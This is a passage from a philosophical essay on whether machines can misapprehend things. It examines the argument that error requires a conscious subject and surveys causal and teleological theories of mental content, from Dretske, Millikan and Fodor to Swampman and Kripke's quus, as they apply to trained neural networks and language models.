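The idea that error requires a subject is older than computers. In *The City of God* (early fifth century), Augustine imagines a sceptic asking whether he might be mistaken in believing that he exists. He answers that if he is mistaken, he exists, because someone who doesn't exist can't be mistaken. In the *Meditations* (1641), Descartes supposes that a supremely powerful and cunning deceiver is doing everything possible to mislead him. He argues that even this deceiver could not make him nothing while he thinks that he is something.

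Augustine's inference shows that whatever is mistaken must exist, but not that it must be conscious. An adding machine also has to exist to print a wrong sum. Descartes comes closer to premise 2, because he counts as thought everything within us of which we are immediately aware. He observes that even if he is dreaming and sees nothing, it still seems to him that he sees. On this view deception always involves awareness, since to be deceived is to think something false and all thinking is conscious. But he derives this from his account of thought, not from examining error. Someone who believes in unconscious thought can agree that the deceiver needs an existing victim and still ask why the victim has to be conscious.

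Descartes's reasoning also works only in the first person. He can't doubt that he is thinking, but he can't use this to find out whether anything else is thinking. When a vending machine accepts a worthless slug, people say that the slug fooled the machine. The customer has certainly cheated the machine's owner, but we can't tell from the owner's loss whether the machine is a conscious subject that mistook the slug for a coin.

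### Whether an illusion needs experience

Philosophers now argue that error requires a conscious subject mainly when they discuss whether consciousness is an illusion. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) defends the view that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion. According to illusionists, our experiences don't have the qualitative "feels" they seem to have. They hold that introspection gives us a partial and distorted view of complicated physical states in our brains, and represents them as simple feels. Frankish compares this to a conjuring trick, which seems magical partly because of what the audience doesn't see.

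Galen Strawson thinks this view refutes itself. In *The Consciousness Deniers* (2018), an essay for The New York Review of Books, he argues that any illusion of having an experience would already be an experience. If a hypnotist makes you seem to feel intense pain, you are in pain, even though you have no injury. He concludes that there is no gap between how an experience seems and how it is.

Daniel Dennett, one of Strawson's main targets, replied that he has never denied that consciousness exists, only that it is what Strawson takes it to be. He calls the illusion a "philosopher's illusion", a false belief that we are directly acquainted with special properties of our experiences. He argues that having an experience doesn't protect anyone from such a belief, just as having cancer doesn't reveal the fundamental nature of cancer. In *The demystification of consciousness*, an article for the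 IAI, Frankish likewise insists that illusionists reject a conception of consciousness and not consciousness itself.

Strawson answered that Dennett had left no room for anything to seem any way. He quoted Dennett as saying that if materialism is true there are "no real seemings", and that our judgements are about the qualities of experience in the way novels are about their characters. The comparison with novels shows that something can be about what doesn't exist. But a novel has its content only because people write and read it, so the comparison helps only those who already accept Dennett's view that our thoughts get their content the same way written words do.

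Frankish answers more directly, by distinguishing two meanings of "seem". If seeming to have a greenish experience means having an introspective experience with the same greenish feel, then seeming to have that feel is enough for having it. Illusionists mean that someone represents herself as having a greenish experience, which she can do without having one. The representation gets its content from its causes or its role in her mental life, not from another feel. Frankish accepts that an illusion needs an audience, but he denies that the audience must be a conscious observer inside the head. Many unintelligent parts of the brain jointly react to the representation, and the smallest unified audience may be the whole organism, or at least its central nervous system.

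If this is right, premise 2 is false. An illusionist has to reject it anyway, at least if "conscious" means phenomenally conscious, because otherwise nobody could ever have been under an illusion, including the illusion of being conscious. But the reply depends on a theory of how unfelt states get their content, and Frankish admits that providing one is a major challenge. Jesse Prinz objects that if the seemings involved in the illusion are felt states, the illusionist hasn't eliminated phenomenal consciousness, and if they are beliefs, they are too coarse to account for the richness of experience. Frankish suggests in his reply, *Not Disillusioned* (2016), that the seemings could be detailed representations without any feel, perhaps drawing on the content of sensory states, but he concedes that this is hand-waving.

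François Kammerer is sympathetic to illusionism but thinks its defenders haven't explained why it is so hard to accept. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, he contrasts the supposed illusion of consciousness with ordinary illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal, but most people readily accept that they are equal after measuring them. It would take a lot to persuade Kammerer that he has no hands, but he can easily imagine that he is hallucinating them. He finds it much harder even to conceive of seeming, introspectively, to have an experience of red without having one.

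Kammerer's explanation, as Frankish summarises it, is that we are born with a rough theory of perception, on which a misleading experience of something affects us exactly as an accurate one would, except that the thing is absent. This theory works well for experiences of snakes, but it produces a contradiction when we apply it to pain. An accurate experience of being in pain includes the pain, so a misleading experience that affected us in exactly the same way would include it too, and the pain would be both present and absent. To state their view coherently, illusionists therefore need a technical concept of illusion, such as a false mental representation that arises systematically and persists whatever we believe.

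This weakens Strawson's case to the extent that it relies on our inability to conceive of such an illusion, since we would be unable to conceive of one whether or not it was possible. Frankish acknowledges that this doesn't show the illusion is possible. In *Can you believe it?*, Kammerer similarly argues only that if illusionism predicts that people will find it absurd, and there are good independent reasons to accept it, its apparent absurdity shouldn't count against it.

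Even if Strawson is right about pain, premise 2 doesn't follow. In his example, the supposed object of the illusion is itself an experience, whereas ropes and snakes are not experiences. The claim that whoever seems to be in pain is in pain doesn't imply that mistaking a rope for a snake requires feeling anything. Premise 2 needs an argument that every kind of seeming is felt, and pain is a poor test case because seeming and being are hardest to separate there.

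### What counts as apprehending

Premise 1 is close to a definition, but someone who hallucinates a snake on a bare path makes a mistake without apprehending any rope. We can cover this case by letting "apprehend" include taking something to exist as well as taking an existing thing to be a certain way. Prabhākara, an Indian philosopher of about the seventh century, denied that anyone ever takes one thing for another. On his theory, a walker who seems to mistake a rope for a snake sees something long and coiled, remembers a snake, and fails to notice the difference between what he sees and what he remembers. If so, the error is a failure to apprehend a difference, and premise 1 is strictly false. But the walker must still see and remember, so a defender could restate the premise to say that misapprehension always involves some apprehension.

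The argument depends most heavily on premise 2, and how plausible that is depends on what "apprehend" means. If apprehending something means being consciously aware of it as being a certain way, premise 2 is trivially true, but premises 1 to 3 show only that machines without consciousness don't make conscious mistakes, which nobody denied. If it means taking something to be a certain way, so that one reasons and acts accordingly, the conclusion is much more interesting, but premise 2 isn't true by definition and needs an argument.

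Some human mistakes suggest that premise 2 is false on this second reading. Beliefs persist through dreamless sleep, so the woman who is wrong about the library's hours is still wrong while she sleeps. A defender can reply that the premise is about subjects, and that she is a conscious subject because she can wake up and bring the belief to mind. That clarification is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why she must be able to have experiences to be mistaken, if no experience makes her belief false while she sleeps.

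Another case comes from the literature that Kammerer discusses. Members of a student fraternity blindfold a new recruit and tell him that a razor is about to cut his throat. He feels something on his skin and judges that he is in pain, then realises that it was only the cold of an icicle. The student was conscious throughout, and he was wrong about his own experience, but it isn't obvious that the judgement also had to be felt in order to be wrong. If he had misjudged the distance to the door, his mistake wouldn't have been about an experience at all.

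These cases give some reason to doubt premise 2 but don't refute it. Its defenders argue that a state can be about something only if it is suitably related to consciousness. Their main opponents try to explain misrepresentation by causes or biological functions, without mentioning experience. Donald Davidson proposed a different requirement, that nobody can be mistaken without having the concept of a mistake. If he is right, some conscious animals can't be mistaken, and consciousness is not the only thing a machine might lack.

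### What the symbols leave open

The words "as such" limit premise 3 to what follows from symbol manipulation alone. Searle allowed that a machine might think for some reason other than the program it runs. Similarly, a symbol-manipulating machine might be conscious because of how it is built, and it could then misapprehend things. Concluding that a particular language model can't be wrong requires the stronger claim that this model isn't conscious, which an argument about symbols alone can't establish. Lin does claim that current models lack phenomenal consciousness, but this might not be true of later ones.

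Evidence for such a claim is hard to get. Turing objected to Jefferson that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, he said, we follow a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. He imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner suggests "a spring day" instead, and the machine replies that this wouldn't scan. He then suggests "a winter's day", and it replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss sustained answers like these as an "easy contrivance".

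Turing is right that if we demanded certainty, we couldn't conclude that other people have minds either. But other people give us more evidence than their answers, since they also have brains and bodies like ours. Language models can now discuss a sonnet at this level, and they learned to do so from an enormous amount of text by people who had feelings about summer and winter. Their answers are therefore weaker evidence of feeling than the same answers would be from a machine that had never processed such text.

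Intuition doesn't settle the matter either. Frankish predicted in 2016 that people would find it natural to treat humanlike robots as conscious during a conversation, but hard to believe that they were conscious when thinking about how they work. His rough proposal is that a conscious subject is a system that produces suitable introspective representations of its mental activity and uses them to adjust that activity. If so, whether a computer is a conscious subject depends on its design, and we can't know that premise 3 is true just from the fact that the computer manipulates symbols.

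### Being right without being able to be wrong

Premise 4 is false as stated. Descartes's "I exist" is a counterexample, because anyone who has that thought is right and could not be wrong. Being unable to go wrong is sometimes a sign of success. A person who could never make a mistake in arithmetic could still get a sum right.

A defender should replace premise 4 with a better principle, that whatever can't be wrong because it has no content can't be right either. Rescher notes that we can always avoid errors of belief by suspending judgement, because if we accept nothing, we accept nothing false. We then accept nothing true either. A stone is permanently in a similar position because it has no states with content.

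This revised premise is very plausible, but it no longer connects with premises 1 to 3. They were supposed to show that a machine can't misapprehend anything, which doesn't imply that none of its states has content. In the case of the robot with the outdated map, perhaps there is nobody for whom the room contains a sofa, and so no misapprehension. The map might still represent a sofa that isn't there, in which case it could also have represented the room correctly before anyone moved the furniture. To rule this out, the defender has to add that nothing misrepresents unless some subject misapprehends. Anyone who thinks the robot's map has content of its own will reject this addition, so the argument can't simply assume it.

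If misrepresentation is possible without consciousness, the argument fails to show that machines understand nothing. Whether they understand anything would still be an open question, since a robot could represent the position of a sofa, rightly or wrongly, without knowing what sofas are for.

### The argument in reverse

Someone who is confident that machines misapprehend things can use premise 2 to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It seems natural to say the chatbot has mistaken Sydney for the capital. By premise 2, only a conscious subject can mistake one thing for another, so the chatbot must be conscious. This is Augustine's inference with "it" in place of "I", and it is as valid as the original argument. The two arguments differ only in whether they start from the machine's lack of consciousness or from its mistakes.

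The reversed argument appeals partly because some mistakes seem more revealing than correct answers. A child who says "went" may be repeating what she has heard, but a child who says "goed" is probably applying a rule, since adults don't say it. Such errors are good evidence of a systematic internal process, but not of consciousness. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network to produce the past tenses of English verbs, and few people would conclude that it felt anything, although during training it added regular endings to irregular verbs much as children do.

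The reversed argument may also prove too much. If a chatbot's false sentence shows that it is a conscious subject, it is hard to see why a payroll program that prints the wrong tax, or a vending machine that accepts a slug, isn't one too. To exclude them, one must show that the chatbot misapprehends something and doesn't merely produce a false output. The false sentence can't show this, since it would look the same in either case. People's saying that the chatbot "was mistaken" doesn't show it either. Turing expected that by the end of the twentieth century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but he thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by an opinion poll.

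Better evidence would come from how the error affects the rest of the system's behaviour. Suppose the chatbot books a hotel in Sydney when asked to plan a visit to the Australian parliament, and describes Canberra as a city with no special role in national politics. This would suggest that one false representation is guiding many of its answers. That would be evidence of misrepresentation, but it would be evidence of consciousness only if we also accept premise 2 in its disputed form.

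Those who keep the original argument must describe every such case as a false output, or at most as misrepresentation without misapprehension. If they choose the first description, they must explain why the chatbot's false sentences fit together and why we can predict its later mistakes from its earlier ones. If they choose the second, they have accepted that a machine's own states can be false, so they have no reason to deny that those states can also be true. Someone who rejects premise 2 can say that the chatbot is mistaken about Australia and experiences nothing, but must then explain what makes any of its states about Australia, if not an experience or a user's interpretation.

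## Misrepresentation without consciousness

Since the late 1970s, several philosophers have tried to explain how a state can be about something, and can be false of it, without mentioning anyone's experience or interpretation. Most begin with causes, which can connect a state of a brain or a machine to the world whether or not anybody notices. Many add biological functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that theories based on functions usually try to explain only what gives a state its content, not how we grasp meanings or are conscious of them. If one of these theories succeeds, a state can misrepresent something although no conscious subject misapprehends anything. The argument from misapprehension then fails, because a machine's lack of consciousness doesn't imply that it makes no errors.

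### A cow on a dark night

The simplest causal theory is that a mental symbol represents whatever causes it. Let HORSE be the state a woman's brain enters when she thinks there is a horse in front of her. On this theory, HORSE means "horse" because horses cause it. Suppose that on a dark night she sees a cow in a field and takes it for a horse. The cow has caused HORSE, so the theory implies that HORSE also represents cows on dark nights. Its content is then "horse or cow on a dark night", and she is right, because there is a cow in the field. The same reasoning makes every other mistake correct. This is the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor made famous.

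The problem also arises when no one makes a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. The question caused her thought, and she made no error, but the thought is about dogs, not questions. Even when a real horse causes HORSE, it does so through reflected light and a pattern on the retina, so a theory of content has to explain why HORSE is about the animal rather than these intermediate causes.

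In 1977 Dennis Stampe suggested that only causes that operate under normal conditions determine content. A tree adds one ring a year in normal weather, so twelve rings mean twelve years, even though a very bad season might leave no ring. Similarly, cows rarely cause HORSE in daylight at a reasonable distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes several problems with this. Retinal patterns also cause HORSE in daylight. And even if HORSE means "horse" in daylight, it might mean "horse or cow" in the dark. We can't exclude this by saying that people see things correctly in daylight, because the theory has to explain what makes a state correct.

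### Information with a job to do

Fred Dretske's theory is based on a relation he calls indication. A state R indicates a condition C if, given the right background conditions, the probability of C given R is one:

P(C | R) = 1

A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if, in that neighbourhood, bells ring only when people press them. If people began making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them, a ring would no longer indicate that a person was there. A squirrel's ring wouldn't falsely indicate a person, because a thing can indicate only what is true.

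Dretske therefore adds the idea of a function. A thing can have a function it fails to perform, as a diseased heart may fail to pump blood. On his account, R represents C if R has the function of indicating C, and R misrepresents when it occurs without C. A doorbell has such a function only because people gave it one, so Dretske looks for functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes. He thinks a state acquires the function of indicating C when natural selection or learning recruits it to cause some movement because it indicates C. For example, a rat may get food by pressing a bar, but only while a light is on. If a state of the rat's brain comes to cause bar-pressing because it indicates that the light is on, it acquires the function of indicating that.

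Dretske saw a difficulty in some ocean bacteria that live where there is little oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the sediment, where there is less oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seems to be one if the magnets have the function of indicating water without oxygen. If their function is instead to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so correctly, and the bacteria died because the field no longer pointed to safety. Natural selection favoured the magnets for indicating both the field and the water, since following the field led the bacteria to the sediment.

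A second way of detecting the sediment wouldn't solve the problem. If the bacteria could also find it by the reduced light there, one could say that their inner state had the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light". In 1986 Dretske proposed that only creatures that can learn have states with a definite content. If an animal can always learn new signs of the same thing, there is no complete list of signs for its state to be about, and the signs have only the thing itself in common.

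Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete when the animal dies, because it then stops learning. Dretske could appeal to signs the animal could have learned, but Loewer wasn't sure this would work. The proposal also seems to imply that innate senses can't misrepresent anything. By 1988 Dretske required learning only for the kind of content that explains behaviour, which left him without an explanation of how innate senses represent distant things.

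Fodor raised two further objections. First, Dretske needs a boundary between the period in which a state acquires its function and the period in which it can be wrong, but learning seldom has a clear end. Second, the training may not determine what the learner has learned. Suppose a teacher trains a pupil to go into the state DOG when she sees dogs, and a fox causes DOG just after her last lesson. The fox would also have caused DOG a day earlier, so it is unclear why she has learned "dog" and not "dog or fox". Appealing to what the teacher meant her to learn relies on the teacher's intentions, which already have content.

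Dretske's strict definition of indication also causes trouble. If R must guarantee C while learning or evolution is recruiting R, then R can't occur even once without C during that time, and few real learners are that reliable. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although he thinks parts of the failure suggest a better theory.

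### What the users of a signal need

Ruth Millikan's theory doesn't require signals to be reliable. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water and the beavers nearby dive for cover. Millikan calls the beavers that dive the consumers of the signal. She thinks the signal's content is whatever had to be true for the consumers' response to help their ancestors survive. Diving helped when there was danger, so the slap means that there is danger. If a beaver slaps its tail at a harmless falling branch, the signal is false. Most slaps could be false alarms, as long as enough were true in the past for diving to be worthwhile.

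In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau applies the same idea to monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one kind of call, look up at another, and look down at a third. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive, so the first means that there is a leopard, the second an eagle, and the third a snake.

The consumer of a signal can also be another system in the same body. In the bacteria, whatever uses the magnets to steer needs them to point towards less oxygen, not north as such. On Millikan's theory, the bar magnet therefore produces a false signal in a creature that doesn't learn and presumably doesn't feel anything.

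In this theory, a thing's function comes from its history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but natural selection preserved them because they pump. This gives Millikan a standard of correctness that no user sets and that doesn't imply anyone ought to do anything.

Paul Pietroski challenges Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called the kimu. They are all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the sensation, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. It seems obvious that the new state represents red, but on Millikan's theory it represents an area free of snorf, because that is what made climbing the hill useful. Millikan accepts this consequence. Carolyn Price defends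 it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to look at the sunrise.

But wanting to see a sunrise is a good reason to climb a hill, and the kimu might not recognise a snorf in front of them. Karen Neander avoids the problem by looking at the system that produces a state instead of the one that uses it. On her account, a state represents what its producer has the function of responding to. The kimu's state therefore represents red, because natural selection could favour brains for responding to red but not for responding to the absence of snorf, which no kimu brain did.

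All these theories connect a state's content to what the state responds to or has corresponded to. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that this makes it hard for them to allow for an error that everyone makes all the time. For example, physical objects may have no colours, in which case our experiences of colour are always wrong in the same way. A theory of content shouldn't rule this out in advance. Her objection suggests that tracking theories don't account for every kind of misrepresentation, though it doesn't affect their account of the ordinary errors of beavers and bacteria.

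### The frog and the pellet

A frog will snap at almost anything small and dark that moves past its eyes, including a lead pellet. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog's visual state is false when it snaps at a pellet.

| Content of the state | Who defends it | Is the pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Frog food | Millikan | Yes |
| Small, dark, moving food | Nicholas Agar | Yes |
| Something small, dark and moving | Neander | No |
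| No single content | Daniel Dennett | There is no fact about this |

Fodor thinks the frog shows that functions can't determine content. If flies and small, dark, moving things always go together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other. We could describe the frog's visual system as a detector of either, and if its content depends on which description we choose, we haven't explained content without appealing to an interpreter.

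The usual reply is that evolution selects a trait for those of its effects that helped to preserve it, even if other effects always accompany them. This is why the heart's function is to pump and not to thump. But this doesn't settle the choice between food and small dark things, because the frog's ancestors fed themselves by responding to small, dark, moving things, so both are part of the explanation. Neander compares a gene in antelopes that changes the shape of their haemoglobin, so that they take up more oxygen and can move to higher ground, where they reach better pasture. Natural selection favoured the gene for all these effects.

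Millikan and Neander each choose one part of this causal chain. Millikan chooses food because the frog's prey-catching system needs it. Neander argues that a frog's eye isn't sensitive to nutrition, so natural selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutrition. On Neander's theory, frogs can still be wrong, as when those with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs. Both theories therefore allow a frog's state to be false without assuming that the frog is conscious.

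Papineau accepts that content is indeterminate in animals that don't have separate beliefs and desires, and Dennett sees no problem with this either. Indeterminacy is easier to accept in a frog than in a person, who can think "that's food" without thinking "that's small and dark". If selection can't explain the difference between these two thoughts, an account of content based on selection leaves out something about human thought.

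### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted a theory of error that makes no use of functions or history. He noticed that the woman's mistake about the cow depends on her ability to respond to horses. Cows on dark nights cause HORSE only because horses do. The reverse isn't true, because if she learned to tell cows from horses in the dark, horses would still cause HORSE. In general, a symbol "X" means X if:

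1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything else causes "X"s, its doing so depends on the law that Xs cause "X"s, and that law doesn't depend on it in return.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a fact about how one law came before another.

Fodor needs the last condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food made it salivate first, but salivating doesn't mean "food".

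In *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, Robert Cummins questions whether the dependence goes only one way. Shrews sometimes cause the thought "mouse" because they look like mice. Shrews might stop causing it because they no longer looked like mice, or because things that look like mice no longer caused the thought. In the second case, mice wouldn't cause it either. Fodor could reply that the first change is smaller, since it requires only that people learn to distinguish shrews from mice, but Cummins doesn't find this persuasive.

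Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a drug or a well-placed electrode could produce almost any brain state directly. An electrode's ability to cause HORSE doesn't seem to depend on horses causing it, so the second condition would rarely hold. It is also unclear why the dependence exists. The natural answer is that foxes cause DOG because people associate foxes with dogs, and DOG means "dog". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this answer relies on DOG's meaning, which Fodor needs to explain by the dependence.

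### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that a collision of particles in a swamp produced an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman would walk into Davidson's house and talk about philosophy, and Davidson's friends would not notice the difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary ancestors and has never learned anything. If content comes from a history of selection or learning, he has no beliefs, and nothing he says is true or false. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Dan Ryder reports that this case was the main reason his colleagues gave, in an informal survey, for not accepting theories based on functions.

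Dretske answered with a story about his old Toyota Tercel. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of the car, identical except that the part resembling a gas gauge doesn't move as the tank empties. Nobody designed that part to do anything, so it isn't broken, though we might say it is. Our first reaction to Swampman may be mistaken in the same way. Millikan and Neander argue that such reactions are irrelevant to their project, which is to discover what content really is, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. A liquid with all the familiar properties of water would not be water if its molecules were different. Similarly, Swampman's states might resemble beliefs without being beliefs.

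These replies are fairly convincing about gauges and kidneys but less so about experience. If Swampman's brain is the same as Davidson's, many people would expect him to have the same sensations. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he sees something red, and that already looks like a state with content. Dretske denied that Swampman would be conscious at all, because he thought consciousness itself depends on content. Others could say that things seem a certain way to Swampman, but that these seemings are neither true nor false. On that view, a creature could be conscious and still be unable to misrepresent anything, at least at first.

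Fodor's theory has no difficulty with Swampman, because Swampman's responses to horses and cows depend on each other just as Davidson's do.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a problem about error that applies to rules as well as to horses. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, he defined a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her previous sums fit both functions. She was already disposed to answer 125, but that doesn't show she meant addition, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she often forgot to carry, we would say she added badly, not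 that she meant something else by "plus". Her dispositions also don't cover every sum, since some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime.

Kripke argued that appealing to a machine doesn't settle the question either. Suppose a machine prints 5 when someone enters 68 and 57. It may be a broken adding machine or a working quus machine. Opening it up would show why it printed 5 and what it will print next, but not whether printing 5 was a fault. Kripke concluded that whether a machine malfunctions "is not a property of the machine itself as a physical object" but depends on the program its designer had in mind.

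Chalmers's conditions for implementing a computation don't defeat this argument. They concern the causal connections between a system's parts, and a machine with a bent gear also has definite causal connections, so it implements some computation perfectly. We can use the conditions to identify that computation, but not to determine whether it is the one the machine should be carrying out.

Natural selection might provide a standard where there is no designer. Suppose evolution gave an animal a mechanism for combining its estimates of two groups of rivals, and none of its ancestors ever met a group as large as 57. The mechanism's past successes fit quus as well as plus. Someone who agrees with Millikan can reply that the mechanism helped the animal's ancestors because its result matched the number of rivals present, and that it matched because the mechanism added. Quus fits the same cases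 but plays no part in this explanation. The same kind of reply distinguishes pumping from thumping, and it seems a good one, provided we can say which of several explanations is right.

Kripke was sympathetic to the view that people have direct access to what they mean. He wrote that it seems bizarre to suppose that I lack direct access to whether I mean addition by "plus". Millikan calls the view that we have this access "meaning rationalism" and rejects it. If the history of my brain determines what I mean, I have no guarantee that I can know it through introspection. Anyone who insists on that guarantee has a reason to look for the source of content in something we are aware of, and so perhaps in consciousness.

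### Whose functions a machine has

In "Machines and the Mental" (1985), Dretske argued that even the most sophisticated computers of the time lacked something essential to thought. They manipulate symbols but have "no access, so to speak, to the meaning of these symbols". He said that unless the symbols have a meaning that doesn't depend on our purposes, their meaning is irrelevant to what the machine does. A payroll program that multiplies 40 by 15 does the same thing whether 40 stands for hours or for sheep.

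One could object that neurons also respond only to chemicals and voltages, but Dretske is interested in why a state has its effects. A state in the rat's brain causes it to press the bar because, when pressing the bar produced food, that state indicated the light. What the state indicates helps explain how the rat's brain came to be connected this way. In an ordinary program, a state has its effects because a programmer arranged them, and her thoughts about the symbols explain the arrangement.

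Dennett draws the opposite conclusion, using the example of a coin detector shipped from America to Panama. Which of its responses there are mistakes depends on the job its new owner chose it for. Dennett and Haugeland add that if the machine arrived there by accident, its first acceptance of a coin would mean nothing, though people might soon find a use for the machine. Even if the detector had a counter that read 1,435,792 after ten years in America, it is hard to see why this kind of memory should make a difference.

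They then describe a man named Jones, who travels to a planet that has "schmorses" where Earth has horses. The two animals look almost exactly alike. When Jones sees a schmorse, those who believe in original intentionality think there must be a fact about whether he mistakenly believes he sees a horse or correctly believes he sees a schmorse. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact, just as there may be none about the detector.

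Dennett argues that people are no different. He imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you build a robot to carry your hibernating body until 2401. It has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots on its own, and it may develop plans unrelated to your interests. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, so does this robot. Richard Dawkins describes animals as survival machines for their genes. On that description, natural selection shaped us to preserve our genes much as you designed the robot to preserve you, so Dennett concludes that our intentionality must be derived too.

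This argument uses "derived" in two senses. A map gets its content from the people who interpret it. Natural selection, as Dennett emphasises, doesn't interpret anything, so it has no thoughts from which ours could get their content. Our intentionality could therefore have come from evolution and still be original, in that it doesn't depend on an interpreter. Dennett's stronger point is that an evolutionary history may support several descriptions of what a state is for, as the frog's does, and that when it does, no further fact determines which is correct. That would make the content of some of our thoughts indeterminate, but it wouldn't make that content depend on an interpreter, as a map's does.

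Dretske thought that the robot might also acquire original intentionality. He told Dennett that it was logically possible for an artefact to acquire it, but not to have it at the moment of its creation. The functions the engineers gave the robot would be theirs, but its own learning could give its states functions that nobody had assigned. Dennett replied that if learning can do this, evolution can do it for innate states as well.

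Dennett put the question in practical terms in *Get Real* (1994), when discussing Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT whose builders wanted it to learn hand-eye coordination during a long "infancy". He remarked that they wouldn't care whether Cog had intrinsic intentionality unless lacking it would make the robot blunder about or destroy itself. Dretske need not claim that lacking it would have such effects. On his account, two robots could behave alike even if one had learned its responses and a programmer had written the other's, but what their internal states indicated would explain only the behaviour of the robot that had learned.

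### States shaped by training

A neural network is closer to the robot that learns. Suppose developers train one to label photographs as "horse" or "cow". They choose the photographs, supply the correct labels and run a procedure that adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. They don't decide which internal states the network will have or what will cause them. They specify its arithmetic and an aim for its training, but they don't specify a rule for recognising horses, so its states can't break one. We can therefore learn very little from Kripke's criterion about when this network goes wrong.

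On Dretske's theory, training can give a machine's internal state a kind of function that a programmer can't. If the state comes to produce the label "horse" because it indicated horses during training, it has something like the function that the rat's brain state acquired. Fodor's joke about the whistle has less force here, because developers often do stop training at a definite moment and leave the weights alone. His question about the fox also has a partial answer. A cow that triggered the "horse" state during training would have led to a correction, so the state's history distinguishes cows from horses even if no such cow ever appeared.

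However, the correction would have come from labels that people chose, which brings back the worry about the teacher. If the network's state means "horse" only because its developers wanted a horse detector, its content still belongs to them. But children also learn words from people who want them to learn particular meanings, and we don't conclude that a child's beliefs belong to her parents. The developers' wishes explain why the training took place, but which states it strengthened and what those states responded to are facts about the network that the developers may not know.

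It is also unclear whether this kind of training counts as selection. Evolution preserves some variants and eliminates others, whereas the usual training procedure calculates a small change to every weight at once. Justin Garson has argued for a broader notion of selection that requires only that some things persist longer than others because of what they do, even if they don't reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no settled view about which processes should qualify.

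Millikan's theory depends less on the contrast between design and learning. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) allows an item to have a "derived proper function", which comes from the function of the device that produced it. An octopus may display a pattern that no octopus has displayed before, and the pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus, because the mechanism that produced it has that function. A training procedure could give functions to the states it produces in the same way. If the procedure got its own function from its designers, a written program and a trained network would differ mainly in how many steps separate their states from human purposes.

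Even if training gives states functions, the problem of the frog returns. Suppose every photograph of a horse in the training set also contained a fence, and one of the network's states responds to fences. The developers show it a field with a fence but no horse, and it prints "horse". On Millikan's theory, the state's meaning depends on what the later parts of the network needed in order to produce correct labels, so it means "horse" and is false. On Neander's theory, the meaning depends on what the state was causally sensitive to, so it means "fence" and is true, and only the printed label is wrong. Experiments on the network could establish what the state responds to, but not which theory to accept.

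For Fodor, how the network acquired its states doesn't matter. We would have to find out whether cows trigger its "horse" state only because horses do. The objection about electrodes is especially serious for networks, because an engineer can set any internal value by typing in a number. Fodor's theory also makes no distinction between a network that learned its weights and one whose random starting weights happened to be identical. For a theory based on history, the second network would be a Swampman. An ordinary copy of a trained network would not be, because someone copied its weights from the original.

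Dretske's theory also leaves open what a network's states have the function of indicating. Training corrected the horse classifier according to whether there was a horse in the photograph. A language model's initial training corrects its predictions about the next piece of text, whether or not that text is true. Its states might therefore have the function of indicating what people tend to write about Canberra, and such a state could be accurate even when the model prints something false about the city.

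## Whether intentionality depends on consciousness

Causal and functional theories imply that a bacterium can misrepresent the water around it without feeling anything. Anyone defending the premise that only a conscious subject apprehends has to show that these theories leave out something that only experience can supply. Few philosophers attempted this until recently. *Consciousness and Intentionality* (Mendelovici and Bourget, 2022) reports that in the past few decades philosophers widely assumed that intentionality and phenomenal consciousness were independent, and that several have now challenged that assumption.

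### Searle's connection principle

An early challenge came from Searle (1990), who argued in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* that any unconscious state with original intentionality must be accessible to consciousness in principle. He called this the connection principle.

His argument starts from what he calls aspectual shape. A state with intentionality always represents its object in some particular way, or under some aspect. Ava's thoughts about Hesperus and Phosphorus are both about Venus, but they have different aspectual shapes. So do a thought about Superman and a thought about Clark Kent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) simplifies the argument to three steps:

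1. Every intentional state has an aspectual shape.
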